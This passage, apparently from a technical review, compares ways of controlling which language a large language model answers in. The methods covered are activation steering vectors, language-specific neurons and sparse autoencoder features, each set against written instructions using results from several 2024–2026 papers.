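The two columns of scores are not quite comparable, because Llama's average is the harmonic mean of the average F and the average R, while Aya's is the plain mean of the 32 language scores. If Llama's scores are averaged the same way as Aya's, difference in means gets 81.9 on Llama and 83.1 on Aya, while the English instruction gets 63.7 and 90.2. Steering therefore worked about equally well on both models, but the English instruction scored more than 26 points lower on Llama. Steering won on Llama largely because Llama often answered in the wrong language when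 given the instruction, although those answers were slightly more relevant than its steered ones.

The choice of settings also favoured steering. *CLaS-Bench* tried each steering method at several layers and strengths and reported the best combination, and it describes no separate set of questions for choosing these settings. But it used only one fixed wording for each instruction. Trying several wordings, or putting the instruction both before and after the question, might have closed part of the gap on Llama.

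### Languages in which steering failed

Difference in means scored above 90 in 19 of the 32 languages on Llama, but in six languages it did worse than at least one instruction. The table also gives each language's resource level on the benchmark's scale, where 5 is the highest.

| Target language | Resource level | Difference in means | Instruction in English | Instruction in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
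| Tibetan | 1 | 8.5 | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| Maltese | 2 | 15.6 | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| Georgian | 2 | 32.9 | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| Kazakh | 3 | 42.1 | 63.7 | 56.6 |
| Swahili | 2 | 49.8 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Slovak | 3 | 77.7 | 83.5 | 52.9 |

Llama can write in these languages, so inability alone does not explain the failures. When instructed in English to answer in Maltese, it did so 94.8% of the time, and the rate for Swahili was 95.8%. With the vector, the rates were 8.7% for Maltese and 51.7% for Swahili. The answers in Maltese were often poor, however, with a relevance of 53.8%. The benchmark used one layer and one strength for all languages, so settings chosen for Maltese might work better.

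A low resource level does not guarantee failure either. Difference in means scored 88.8 on Norwegian, which is at level 1, like Tibetan. Norwegian closely resembles Danish and Swedish, which may help.

The opposite happened for English, where difference in means scored 95.9 and the instruction scored 7.1. Steering still leads on Llama when English is excluded, with plain averages of 81.5 for difference in means and 65.5 for the English instruction.

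### Why a good classifier can be a poor steering vector

The probe, discriminant and principal-component methods also add a vector of fixed length to the residual stream, but they choose its direction differently.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer. It learns weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for activations h from the target language and low for activations from other languages. *CLaS-Bench* trained each probe on 100,000 samples of each kind, then used w, scaled to length 1, as the steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations raises the probe's confidence in the target language more than adding any other vector of the same length.

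Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference in means and corrects it for the variation within each language:

v = Σ⁻¹ (m(target) − m(others))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations among texts in the same language. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to coordinates that vary little, because even a small shift in one of them reliably indicates the language.

This helps classification but can hurt steering. In an invented example, the means of two languages differ by (4, 0.2), and the standard deviations within each language are 2 and 0.1, with no correlation. Both coordinates separate the languages equally well, by two standard deviations. The discriminant vector is (4/2², 0.2/0.1²) = (1, 20), which lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. A step of length 5 in this direction moves the first coordinate by 0.25, or 6% of the gap between the languages,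 and the second by about 5, or 25 times the gap. If later layers determine the output language from the first coordinate, the text will stay in the old language, while the second coordinate will be far outside its normal range. A step of the same length along the difference in means moves the state by about (5, 0.25), or 1.25 times the gap in each coordinate.

A probe can have the same problem, since it is trained to tell languages apart and not to find the coordinates that later layers use. In Llama, the probes classified languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, yet steering with them scored 9.0 for Greek and 14.5 for Arabic, compared with 95.7 for English. The steered answers were still relevant but mostly in the prompt language. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the trained methods overfit to peculiarities of their data.

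However, probe directions can steer well under other conditions. Michaelov and colleagues used them to make eight models finish a story in a language other than the one it began in, with 12 pairs of languages drawn from English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. For a state that is not yet in the target language's region, their minimal push is

θ = ((t − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

where t is the score at which the probe is confident enough of the target language. Adding θ raises the score to exactly t. They applied this at every layer. It beat difference in means on five of the eight models, lost on EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 1B, and showed no clear difference on Qwen 3 8B. The low probe scores in *CLaS-Bench* may therefore owe as much to the fixed push at a single layer as to the direction itself.

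Michaelov and colleagues still think that bad probes explain the losses. On EuroLLM, their method worked only when steering into English or from English to Spanish. A probe for two languages divides the whole activation space in two, so the "not English" side also contains the states for every other language the model knows, and moving a state there may not produce the intended language.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. *CLaS-Bench* applied it to each language separately. It subtracted the language's mean, kept the 20 strongest components, and built the steering vector from the part of the current state that lies along them. Subtracting the mean removes what distinguishes German from Russian on average, so the remaining components describe how German texts differ from one another, perhaps in topic or style. On Llama, the method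 severely degraded the text. With Danish as the target, fastText classified 85.5% of the answers as Danish, but their relevance was only 9.7%. On Aya, at a different layer, the method had almost no effect.

Principal components work much better if the analysis includes both languages. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pooled activations from two languages, calculated 150 components and kept the one that best separated the languages. The models were Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When this component was used as the steering vector at layer 18 of Qwen, 99.4% of the characters in answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. The poor result in *CLaS-Bench* therefore seems to come from leaving out the contrast between languages.

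Srivastav also claims that the steered text keeps its meaning, but the evidence for this is weaker. The tests measured the language, repetition and variety of the output, so the only evidence about meaning comes from sample texts. In one sample, an English sentence about a diabetes researcher led to a Spanish reply that began with a misspelt word, expressed hope that the information would be useful, and then asked what the question was about.

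### Layer and strength

The best steering strength, α, depends on the layer. In Llama, an α of 1 was enough at early layers, where strong steering made answers incoherent, while an α of 5 worked best around layer 20 of 32. Difference in means scored over 80 even with the weak steering at early layers. At late layers, answers stayed relevant under strong steering.

*CLaS-Bench* concludes that late layers store language more separately from the rest of the text. A simpler explanation is possible, because every layer adds to the residual stream and states tend to grow longer with depth. A push of length 5 would be half as long as an early state of length 10 but only a tenth as long as a late state of length 50. An early push also passes through more layers, which can amplify an error or undo a useful change. Measuring the push relative to the length of the state would help distinguish these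 explanations.

The best layer to steer depends on the model. Aya did best with strong steering at an early layer (an α of 10 at layer 4). Michaelov and colleagues first tuned their methods on Llama 3.2 1B, where difference in means worked best in the last third of the layers, with the raw difference added once. Srivastav found that the best layer also depends on the language pair and the direction of the change. In Qwen, which has 24 layers, steering worked best at layers 17 to 23 from English to Chinese, at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 from English to Spanish, and at layers 12 to 17 from Spanish to English. Steering at the last layer produced a high share of text in the target language, but the text often collapsed into repetition.

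Languages become easier to tell apart in deeper layers. In Llama, the similarity between the vectors of different languages fell from layer to layer and was lowest at layers 22 to 32, and most language neurons were in layers 24 to 28. But the layer where languages are easiest to tell apart is not always the best one to steer. Languages also become easier to tell apart in Aya's deeper layers, yet difference in means worked best at layer 4.

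Languages in the same family also have similar vectors, as seen in the Romance languages (Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and Romanian), the Germanic languages and the Slavic languages. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that steering between related languages might require less force. The similarity could also make it harder to produce the intended language instead of a close relative. On Aya, difference in means produced the target language in 96.9% of cases for Czech but only 60.5% for Slovak, and in 94.9% for Swedish but only 68.8% for Danish. One concert review that should have been in Slovak contained the Czech phrase "hudební zážitek" (musical experience). The classifier may also confuse close relatives, but it labelled 99.5% of Aya's answers as Danish when an English instruction asked for Danish, so classifier error can't fully explain the lower Danish result.

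### Combining instructions and steering

A developer can use an instruction and a vector together. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested each alone and both together, using a single SAE feature as the language vector.

For translation from English, an instruction naming the target language worked better than steering. Llama 3.1 8B translated into German 100% of the time with the instruction and 97% with steering. The gap was larger in BLEU score, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a reference translation: 37.6 with the instruction and 18.3 with steering. Zwirner and colleagues found that most steered translations were correct, but the model kept writing after completing them. For example, one Spanish translation ended in a long string of "2.2.2.2".

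The result changed on a harder task, in which the model read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. The table shows the share of answers in the target language and, in brackets, the share of those answers that GPT-4 judged correct.

| Target | Instruction | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% (75%) | 38% (71%) | 84% (71%) |
| Spanish | 29% (62%) | 80% (55%) | 95% (67%) |
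| Chinese | 20% (65%) | 82% (58%) | 96% (57%) |

Combining the vector with the instruction produced the target language far more often than the instruction alone, and those answers were correct about as often. For German, neither method worked well alone, but together they more than doubled the share of answers in German. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that the vector strengthens the model's response to the instruction instead of causing the switch by itself.

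The size of the gain is uncertain. Each language had only 100 questions, so the 65% figure for Chinese is based on 20 answers. The team tried three features per language and reported the best. They also used the base version of Llama, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so the instruction probably worked less well than it would in a chat model.

Combining two steering vectors is harder than combining a vector with an instruction. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) asked nine instruction-tuned models to answer in one of nine languages while also showing a trait, such as formality or humour. Written instructions scored 72.4 on a harmonic mean of language, trait and relevance. Adding one fixed-strength vector for the language and another for the trait scored 49.6, with 70.6 for English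 and 26.5 for Arabic.

These figures do not contradict the 84.5 for difference in means on Llama, because the task was different and the vectors acted at every layer instead of one. To improve on fixed strengths, Gurgurov and colleagues trained a gate for each vector and layer, which calculates the strength from the current state:

α = w·h + b

A gate keeps the vector's direction fixed but changes its strength, which can be large for one token and close to zero for another. Gates trained separately for language and trait scored 64.8 when used together. Each had been trained on states that the other vector had not changed. Gates trained together scored 82.5, about 10 points more than instructions. This comparison is uneven because the gates were trained on example answers with the desired language and trait, while the instructions involved no training.

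Steering also lowered two Llama models' average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 70.7% to 63.9% with gates trained together and to 41.6% with two vectors of fixed strength.

### Writing training data in low-resource languages

Many languages have too few labelled texts to train a classifier, so developers ask a large model to write some. In June 2026, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* applied language vectors to this task in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese, Javanese and Sundanese. It used two Gemma 2 models and two Llama 3.1 models, of 8 to 70 billion parameters, to write texts with a given topic or sentiment. It then trained a smaller model, XLM-R, on these texts and measured how well XLM-R classified human-written texts.

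The prompts already asked for text in the target language, so this test also combines an instruction with a vector. Without example texts in the prompt, language vectors raised the classifier's F1 score by 1.7 to 3.2 points on average, depending on the model and layer. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false labels. With examples, the gain was 1.2 to 2.7 points. Individual results varied widely. For Amharic, steering raised the score by 8.5 to 10.6 points with texts from Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 1.9 points when applied at an early layer of Gemma 2 9B. Only about a third of the results without examples were statistically significant.

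The models also needed very different steering strengths (α). The paper used values from 1 to 4 for Llama, which often produced repetitive or empty text at the higher values, and from 25 to 100 for Gemma, which remained stable even at 100.

For each language, task and layer, the paper chose the best of four steering strengths on a separate validation set. This makes the gains look larger, because the best of four noisy attempts will often beat a single unsteered one even if steering does nothing. For prompts without examples, a language vector at an early layer helped in 86% of cases with strengths chosen this way, but in 73% when the paper used one strength for all languages.

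A second type of vector raises a more basic doubt about why the texts improved. For each language, the "quality" vector is the average activation on the human originals minus the average on machine-made back-translations. These vectors gave somewhat larger gains than language vectors in most zero-shot tests. In the Llama models, the two vectors pointed in almost exactly opposite directions for most languages, even though both brought gains. At an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the language vector for Slovak raised the score by 4.0 points and the quality vector by 4.3.

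If steering a model in opposite directions improves the data about equally, the language component may not be the cause. Both types of vector often made the generated texts more varied, and variety can help a classifier even if individual texts get worse. Language steering lowered Gemma 3 27B's ratings of the texts for fluency, correct language and correct label in two thirds of cases. At an early layer of Llama 3.1 70B, the ratings fell by about 10%. Random vectors of the same length, like those in Srivastav's experiment, would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

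## Experiments on neurons and sparse features tied to one language

A language vector changes every entry of the residual stream, so its success does not show which parts of a model determine the output language. The model might rely on a few components that are each specific to one language, or on thousands that each push the state slightly towards a language. Researchers have searched for language-specific components among single neurons, single entries of the residual stream and the features of sparse autoencoders.

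### Language neurons

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which updates each token separately. A neuron is one unit of this network. It computes a number a, called its activation, from the token's current state and adds a·w to the residual stream, where the vector w is the same for every token. Researchers ablate a neuron by setting a to zero, so that the neuron adds nothing.

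Tang and colleagues (2024) searched the models BLOOM and Llama 2 for neurons that are active in only a few languages. Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, use the same method and set it out in detail. For each neuron, they estimate the probability that its activation is positive in each language, then divide these probabilities by their sum to get shares q that add up to 1. The neuron's score is the entropy of the shares:

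H = −Σ q log q

Entropy is low when one language has most of the total. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of German tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of French tokens. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.64 with natural logarithms, compared with 1.10 for a neuron equally active in all three languages. But a neuron active on 0.4% of German tokens and 0.05% of the others has the same entropy, even though it is rarely active in any language. The method therefore also requires a neuron to be among the most active for at least one language.

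Tang and colleagues then steered the model by switching selected neurons on or off. Kojima and colleagues (2024) instead ranked neurons by how well their average activation over a sentence predicts that sentence's language, and replaced the activations of the best predictors during generation.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later tested both methods on Llama 2. The prompt asked for a translation from English into "a target language" without naming one, so only the intervention could determine the language. Tang's method produced the intended language in 72.3% of cases on the 7B model and 63.7% on the 13B model, while Kojima's did so in 60.8% and 47.4%. Results depended heavily on the language. On the 13B model, Tang's method succeeded in 99.3% of cases for Chinese but only 14.7% for German. In *CLaS-Bench*, language neurons performed nearly as well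 as difference in means on Llama.

Changing a selected set of neurons can therefore change the model's output language. Testing whether the model normally depends on those neurons requires ablating them.

### Removing neurons and adding a direction

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested both kinds of intervention on Qwen3-4B, a bilingual model with 350,208 neurons in 36 layers. They first built a direction from the output vocabulary by averaging the unembedding vectors of five common English words and subtracting the average for five common Chinese characters. A neuron got a high score if it met two conditions. Its activation had to change when a Chinese prompt replaced an English one, and its vector w had to point along the English–Chinese direction. The score is the product of the two:

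I = (d · w) × Δa

The 50 neurons with the highest scores were all in the last four layers, and ablating them did not change the output language. Ablating up to 200 neurons produced no Chinese either, although according to one passage this larger test was run on a related model, Qwen2.5-3B.

Adding the direction worked far better. When Liu, Li and Wu added it, pointing towards Chinese, to the last token's state at layer 20 during each step of generation, the model answered 99.1% of 580 English prompts in Chinese. An answer counted only if it was fluent, factually correct and had more than ten Chinese characters. The model switched to Chinese abruptly at an α of about 30, and raising α above 40 brought no further gain. With α at 50, steering worked between layers 9 and 22, but it destroyed the text in the first few layers and had no effect from layer 24 onwards.

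Liu, Li and Wu conclude that attention spreads the choice of language over many components, and that the late neurons only respond to that choice. The result fits this account, but ablation tests whether the neurons are necessary, while adding a direction tests whether the direction is sufficient. Removing some of the push towards English does not add a push towards Chinese. The 50 neurons are also only 0.014% of the total, and if other neurons or attention heads carry the same signal, removing these 50 will change nothing. The experiment is good evidence against a small set of indispensable neurons, but it doesn't contradict the finding that activating neurons can steer the model.

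The direction also failed on 16 of the 19 models tested, including all the Llama and Gemma models. Liu, Li and Wu attribute those failures to a lack of bilingual training. That explanation is hard to accept, because other researchers have steered Llama and Gemma into Chinese with vectors made from average activations. The direction itself is a more likely cause, because it comes from the vectors the model uses after its last layer, and the middle layers of some models may encode language differently. Another of the paper's conditions for success is that the last feed-forward network contributes between 0.3 and 1.1 times as much along the direction as the stream entering that layer. Yet the paper lists a ratio of 0.20 for language in Qwen3-4B, where steering worked.

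### Overwriting entries of the residual stream

Zhong and colleagues looked for language information in individual entries of the residual stream, which they call dimensions. They compared the states of Llama 2 13B at layer 22 with those at the last layer and found that most entries changed little, but a few changed substantially. The logit lens begins to show English words at about layer 22, so they suspected that these few entries convert a shared representation into the target language.

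They use two methods to find the entries for a language. With parallel text, they average the last layer's states separately over 50 English sentences and their translations, then keep the K entries that differ most. With text in the target language alone, they compare the average states at a middle layer and the last layer. During generation, they overwrite the chosen entries at one layer with α times the target language's last-layer average.

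Suppose the last-layer averages are (1, 2, 1, 7) for English and (1, 3, 8, 6) for German, and K is 1. The third entry differs most, so we overwrite it. With an α of 0.4, a state of (5, 2, 1, 7) becomes (5, 2, 3.2, 7). Unlike adding a vector, overwriting an entry twice with the same value has the same effect as doing it once. But it also loses anything else the model had stored in that entry.

Zhong and colleagues used 400 entries, which is 7.8% of the residual stream in Llama 2 13B and 9.8% in the other models, though they describe the set as small and sparse. Fewer entries worked nearly as well. They multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU score of those outputs, and on Llama 2 7B this product was 13.6 with 50 entries, 14.9 with 100 and 15.8 with 400.

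Many of the entries are not specific to one language. Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 entries, and French and Spanish shared 152. Even French and Japanese shared 88, while two random selections of 400 from 4,096 would share about 39. These figures come from the method that uses no parallel text. It doesn't compare languages, so it may also pick up entries that change between layers for every language. The two methods agreed on 44.6% of entries when each selected 400 and on 77.6% when each selected 50, so the entries that change most are the best candidates for encoding language.

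Overwriting produced the right language more often than the neuron methods, in 91% to 97% of cases on the two Llama 2 models. Its advantage in translation quality is less clear. On Llama 2 13B, Tang's method scored 22.4 BLEU, compared with 18.1 for overwriting with parallel text. But BLEU covers only outputs in the right language, so a method that succeeds mainly on easy sentences gets an inflated score. The paper's text and results table also give different figures for the lead over Tang's method. In a question-answering test, Tang's neurons did slightly better on the 7B model and worse on the 13B model.

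### Features that separate languages

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron is for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these things. An SAE first turns a state x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

A and b are learned numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and c is a constant vector. Each feature has its own direction d in the residual stream. One open set of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B has 16,384 features per layer, although the residual stream has only 3,584 entries.

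Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a score for how closely a feature is tied to one language. They ran parallel sentences in ten languages through the model and took the feature's average activation in each. The feature's score for a language is its average in that language minus the mean of the other nine averages. If a feature averages 8 on Chinese text and 0.5 on each of the others, its score for Chinese is 7.5. For most languages, one feature scored well above the rest.

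Because the score is a difference, it favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 50 in Chinese and 40 in every other language would score 10 and outrank the feature above, although it is much less specific to Chinese.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether such features respond only to the words of a language. They took short sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish beginning than it did alone, and activated the feature for its own language less. Both effects were larger for French than for Korean. The features therefore also respond to the language of the preceding text, which fits the earlier evidence that the last token can encode an output language different from the word's own.

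To test what depends on a feature, Deng and colleagues removed its direction from the state. With u for the direction scaled to length 1, the rule is

x ← x − (u · x)u

For a state of (5, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the product u · x is 4.6, so the rule subtracts 4.6u = (2.76, 3.68) and leaves (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along u. The researchers then measured the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next tokens. Ablating a language's top two features raised the loss far more on text in that language than on text in others. For French, ablating both features together raised the loss in some layers by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each one alone. But in several layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and ablating it raised the loss on Spanish text too.

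### Using features to control a language vector

These features can also determine when to apply an ordinary language vector. Deng and colleagues add a vector from French to Japanese only at tokens where the top two French features are active. Once those features are no longer active in a token's state, the vector is not added, so steering at several layers does not keep pushing the same state. This is an on/off version of the gates that Gurgurov and colleagues later trained.

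Deng and colleagues compared gated vectors at three layers with an ungated vector at one layer on a task in which the model had to continue a text in a different language. A continuation counted as a success if a classifier recognised the target language, whether or not it fitted the original text. The gated vectors had the higher success rate for 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the rate rose from 77.0% to 91.2% for Chinese but fell from 88.4% to 78.0% for Thai. The gated vectors also usually did less damage to the model's predictions on text in other languages.

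The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the gate from that of using three layers. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) later tested gated and ungated vectors at a single layer each. On a translation task, the gated vector scored 22.6 and the ungated vector 22.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B the gated vector scored only 10.8, against 23.9 for the ungated one. The gate may therefore help mainly when steering at several layers.

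### Switching language with one feature

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, went further and changed a single feature. For each target language, they found the three features whose activations differed most between English sentences and their translations. They then added the average difference to one feature's activation at one layer while the model continued an English prompt. If the difference is Δ, the rebuilt state changes by

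(f + Δ)d − fd = Δd

This is the usual steering rule, with the feature's direction as the vector and Δ as the strength. The SAE is used only to choose the direction.

The test used 500 English prompts. The table shows the share of Gemma 2 9B's outputs that were in the target language. The second column shows the results for a written instruction ("Please generate in Chinese").

| Target | One feature | Instruction |
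|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

Steering had an advantage in this comparison because Chou and colleagues tried three features per language and reported the best, but tried only one wording of the instruction. They also gave the instruction to a different version of the model, which Google had trained to follow instructions.

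Chou and colleagues measured meaning by the similarity between the prompt and the output, counting outputs in the wrong language as zero. Dividing their scores by the shares in the table gives the average for outputs in the right language alone, which is about 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for the instruction. The instructed outputs were closer in meaning to the prompt, but not necessarily better, since a model that only translated the prompt would score very high.

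Chou and colleagues also looked for the source of the language features. At layer 29, a single attention head contributed more than any other to each of the four languages' features. At layer 30, the contributions were weak and scattered, and the features seemed to come mostly from the previous layer. These measurements show which components line up with the features, but the researchers did not ablate the head to test whether it is necessary.

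### Finding features with random tokens

The methods of Deng and Chou need text in several languages. LangFIR, which Wong and colleagues published in April 2026, needs sentences only in the target language, which it contrasts with random strings of tokens. Many features are active in every German sentence because they respond to spaces and punctuation. Those features should also be active in the random strings, while a feature specific to German should not be.

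The method has five steps:

1. Collect about 100 sentences in the target language. For each one, create a random sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens from the model's vocabulary, each with equal probability.
2. Run both sets through the model, convert the states at one layer into SAE features, and average each feature over the tokens of a sample.
3. Keep the features that are active in nearly all the real sentences. The threshold was 100% in the main analysis and between 80% and 100% in the steering tests.
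4. Remove every feature that is active in the same share of random sequences.
5. Rank the remaining features by their average activation. Multiply the direction of each top feature by its average activation, add up the results and scale the sum to length 1. This is the language vector.

In an invented example for German with a threshold of 100%, the filter would treat three features as follows:

| Feature responds to | Active in German sentences | Active in random sequences | Result |
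|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces and punctuation | 100% | 100% | removed in step 4 |
| German text | 100% | 4% | kept |
| Recipes | 12% | 0% | rejected in step 3 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost all the features that passed step 3 were also active in random sequences, so the random-token filter left fewer than five per language. A single feature, which could be found with ten sentences, was enough for strong steering. Without the filter, the share of outputs in the target language fell by a factor of about 18.

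Ablating the top two features for Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese raised the loss on text in that language and hardly changed it on text in the other languages. The increase was generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese.

English was the exception, as it had fewer features than the other languages, its top feature was barely active, and ablating its features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts, so many features each encode a little English. This fits the evidence for a common space that is biased towards English. The method may also contribute. If the vocabulary contains many pieces of English words, random sequences will contain them too, and the filter will remove English features along with punctuation features.

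LangFIR found a few language-specific features, which is compatible with Liu, Li and Wu's finding of a distributed direction. A single SAE feature has a direction in the residual stream that may have thousands of non-zero entries. With four entries, for example, the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) counts as one feature but involves all four entries equally, and many neurons and attention heads may write to it. The number of features found also depends on LangFIR's strict filter, which excludes features that are active in only half of all German sentences, even though they may help the model write German.

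### Steering against instructions on two tasks

Wong and colleagues compared LangFIR with seven other steering methods and a written instruction on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first task was translation from English into 12 languages. Only the instruction named the target language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU score of those outputs. In the second task, the model read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in one of five other languages. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The table gives averages over the three models.

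| Method | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Difference in means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| SAE difference | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| Gated difference in means | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Discriminant analysis | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Overwriting, parallel text | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Overwriting, one language | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Principal components | 2.6 | 12.6 |
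| No intervention | 1.6 | 13.2 |

The instruction was the best method for translation on every model, but the worst on average for question answering. Wong and colleagues conjecture that a long English passage gives the model a momentum towards English that an instruction cannot reliably overcome, while steering acts on the internal state directly. The instructed models did almost always answer in English, but this does not establish why. The instruction came before the passage, far from the start of the answer, and all three models were base versions. Moving the instruction to the end, or using a chat model, would show how much of the failure comes from the English passage itself.

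The reversal is not peculiar to one experiment, since Zwirner and colleagues found the same pattern, but they also used a base model.

On question answering, a baseline model with no intervention scored 13.2, perhaps because names and numbers in an English answer can match those in the reference. This was higher than the score with the instruction. All the steering methods beat the instruction, but discriminant analysis, principal components and both forms of overwriting did no better than the baseline.

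LangFIR's lead over difference in means is small and uneven. On Gemma 3 4B, it did worse at question answering (20.0 against 21.7). In translation with Llama, it scored much higher for Indonesian (24.1 against 15.6) but failed almost completely for Dutch (2.7 against 23.7) and Vietnamese (4.5 against 19.7). Wong and colleagues chose layers and steering strengths using only Chinese, Spanish, French and German, and they say that this choice and the quality of the SAEs may explain such failures.

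Wong and colleagues got much worse results with the overwriting method than its inventors, Zhong and colleagues, did. On Llama 3.1 8B without parallel text, it scored 6.6 in Wong and colleagues' tests and 19.5 in the original ones. The two teams used different sets of languages, but even the best of the four languages they shared reached only 14.0 in the later tests. Wong and colleagues intervened only at the last token of each step, which may have suited their own method better.

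### SAEs trained on many languages

The quality of an SAE depends on its training text, and a feature for a rare language may never form if that text is mostly English. In May 2026, *Multilingual Steering by Design* tested this by training two sets of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The total amount of text and the other settings were the same for both sets. The paper gives the size of each corpus as 2.1 billion tokens, but its 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens each cover only about 123 million.

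The test was hard because each prompt was in one language and the vector had to push the output into another. On Gemma, multilingual SAEs did better than English-only ones on both output language and the quality of translations and summaries. On Llama, the gains were smaller and mostly in quality. The paper reports its main results as differences from existing open SAEs, so they show an improvement but not how good the steered text was.

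The paper also proposes a rule for choosing a layer without trying them all. The idea is that steering needs a layer where languages still share enough structure to keep the meaning, but are distinct enough for a vector to pick one. The rule starts from a language vector for each of N languages at a given layer and calculates the correlation between every pair. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table, the two measures are

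shared alignment = λ₁ / N

separability = 1 − λ₁ / N

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to N, so the first measure, alignment, is the share of the total that one common axis explains. For three language vectors, alignment is 1 if they are parallel (λ₁ is 3) and a third if they are uncorrelated (all eigenvalues are 1). The rule selects layers where both measures are 0.5.

This gave layers 14 and 23 of 42 for Gemma and layers 13 to 15 of 32 for Llama. Steering from one language to another worked best near those layers. When the vector only reinforced the language of the prompt, the best layers were later in Llama and earlier in Gemma.

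The measure of alignment ignores sign. If the French and Spanish vectors point one way and the Chinese vector points the opposite way, λ₁ is again 3 and the alignment is 1, although the vectors separate Chinese from the other two. A high value therefore does not prove that languages share meaning at that layer. The rule also does not carry over to every method. Chou and colleagues changed single features in the same Gemma model and preserved meaning best for Spanish and French at layers 29 to 36. The paper itself treats 0.5 as a working definition of balance, not as the best possible cutoff.

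The rule found no suitable layer for the open SAEs of Llama 3.1 8B, and steering with differences over all their features had almost no effect. The paper suggests that English-heavy training data and the design of the SAEs caused this. But Wong and colleagues used SAEs from the same open collection, and in their tests on Llama, a difference over all features scored only 4.7, while LangFIR scored 23.4 with a few selected features. These SAEs therefore contain usable language features, and much of the weak steering may come from including all the others.

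### How much of a dialect selected neurons can reproduce

Dialects are a harder test for the idea of separate components, because they share most of their words and grammar. Arabic models tend to answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, even when a user writes in a dialect. In July 2026, Elozeiri and colleagues tried to steer two Arabic models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, into Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic. They selected neurons with the entropy method and calculated vectors from the same sentences translated into dialect and standard Arabic.

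The selected neurons were mostly in the last layers, with 69.5% of ALLaM's in just three of its 32 layers. The dialects shared far more neurons with one another than with standard Arabic. Elozeiri and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number in at least one of the sets. Between standard Arabic and a dialect, the overlap averaged 0.09 in ALLaM and 0.14 in Fanar, compared with 0.40 and 0.55 between two dialects.

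They then compared the neurons with the dialect vectors. Each neuron can move the state only along its own vector w, so a set of neurons can reproduce only the part of a direction that a combination of their vectors can form. If the dialect direction is (3, 4) and the only selected neuron writes along (1, 0), it can supply only the 3. The selected neurons made up less than 1% of all neurons and could reproduce between 5% and 21% of the dialect direction, which is a lot for so few neurons but still leaves out most of the direction.

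The steering results fit this measurement. Amplifying the neurons strengthened some dialects when the prompt was already in dialect, but it could not produce a dialect from a prompt in standard Arabic. Adding the vector worked with both kinds of prompt. In ALLaM, adding it to only the first 10 to 20 tokens was enough, and the model then continued in the dialect without it. Fanar needed it throughout the answer.

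Limited coverage may not be the only reason the neurons failed on standard Arabic prompts. Elozeiri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. If a neuron for Egyptian Arabic has an activation near zero on a standard Arabic prompt, multiplying it by 4 still leaves it near zero, whereas the vector adds the same amount whatever the current activation. Setting the neurons to the values they have on Egyptian text, much as Kojima and colleagues replaced activations, would distinguish between the two explanations.

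## Tests on prompts that models answer in the wrong language

Most of the vectors described so far had to push a model into one language when the rest of the prompt favored another. Language confusion is easier in one respect, because the prompt already makes clear which language the user wants and the vector only has to strengthen that request.

### What the Language Confusion Benchmark measures

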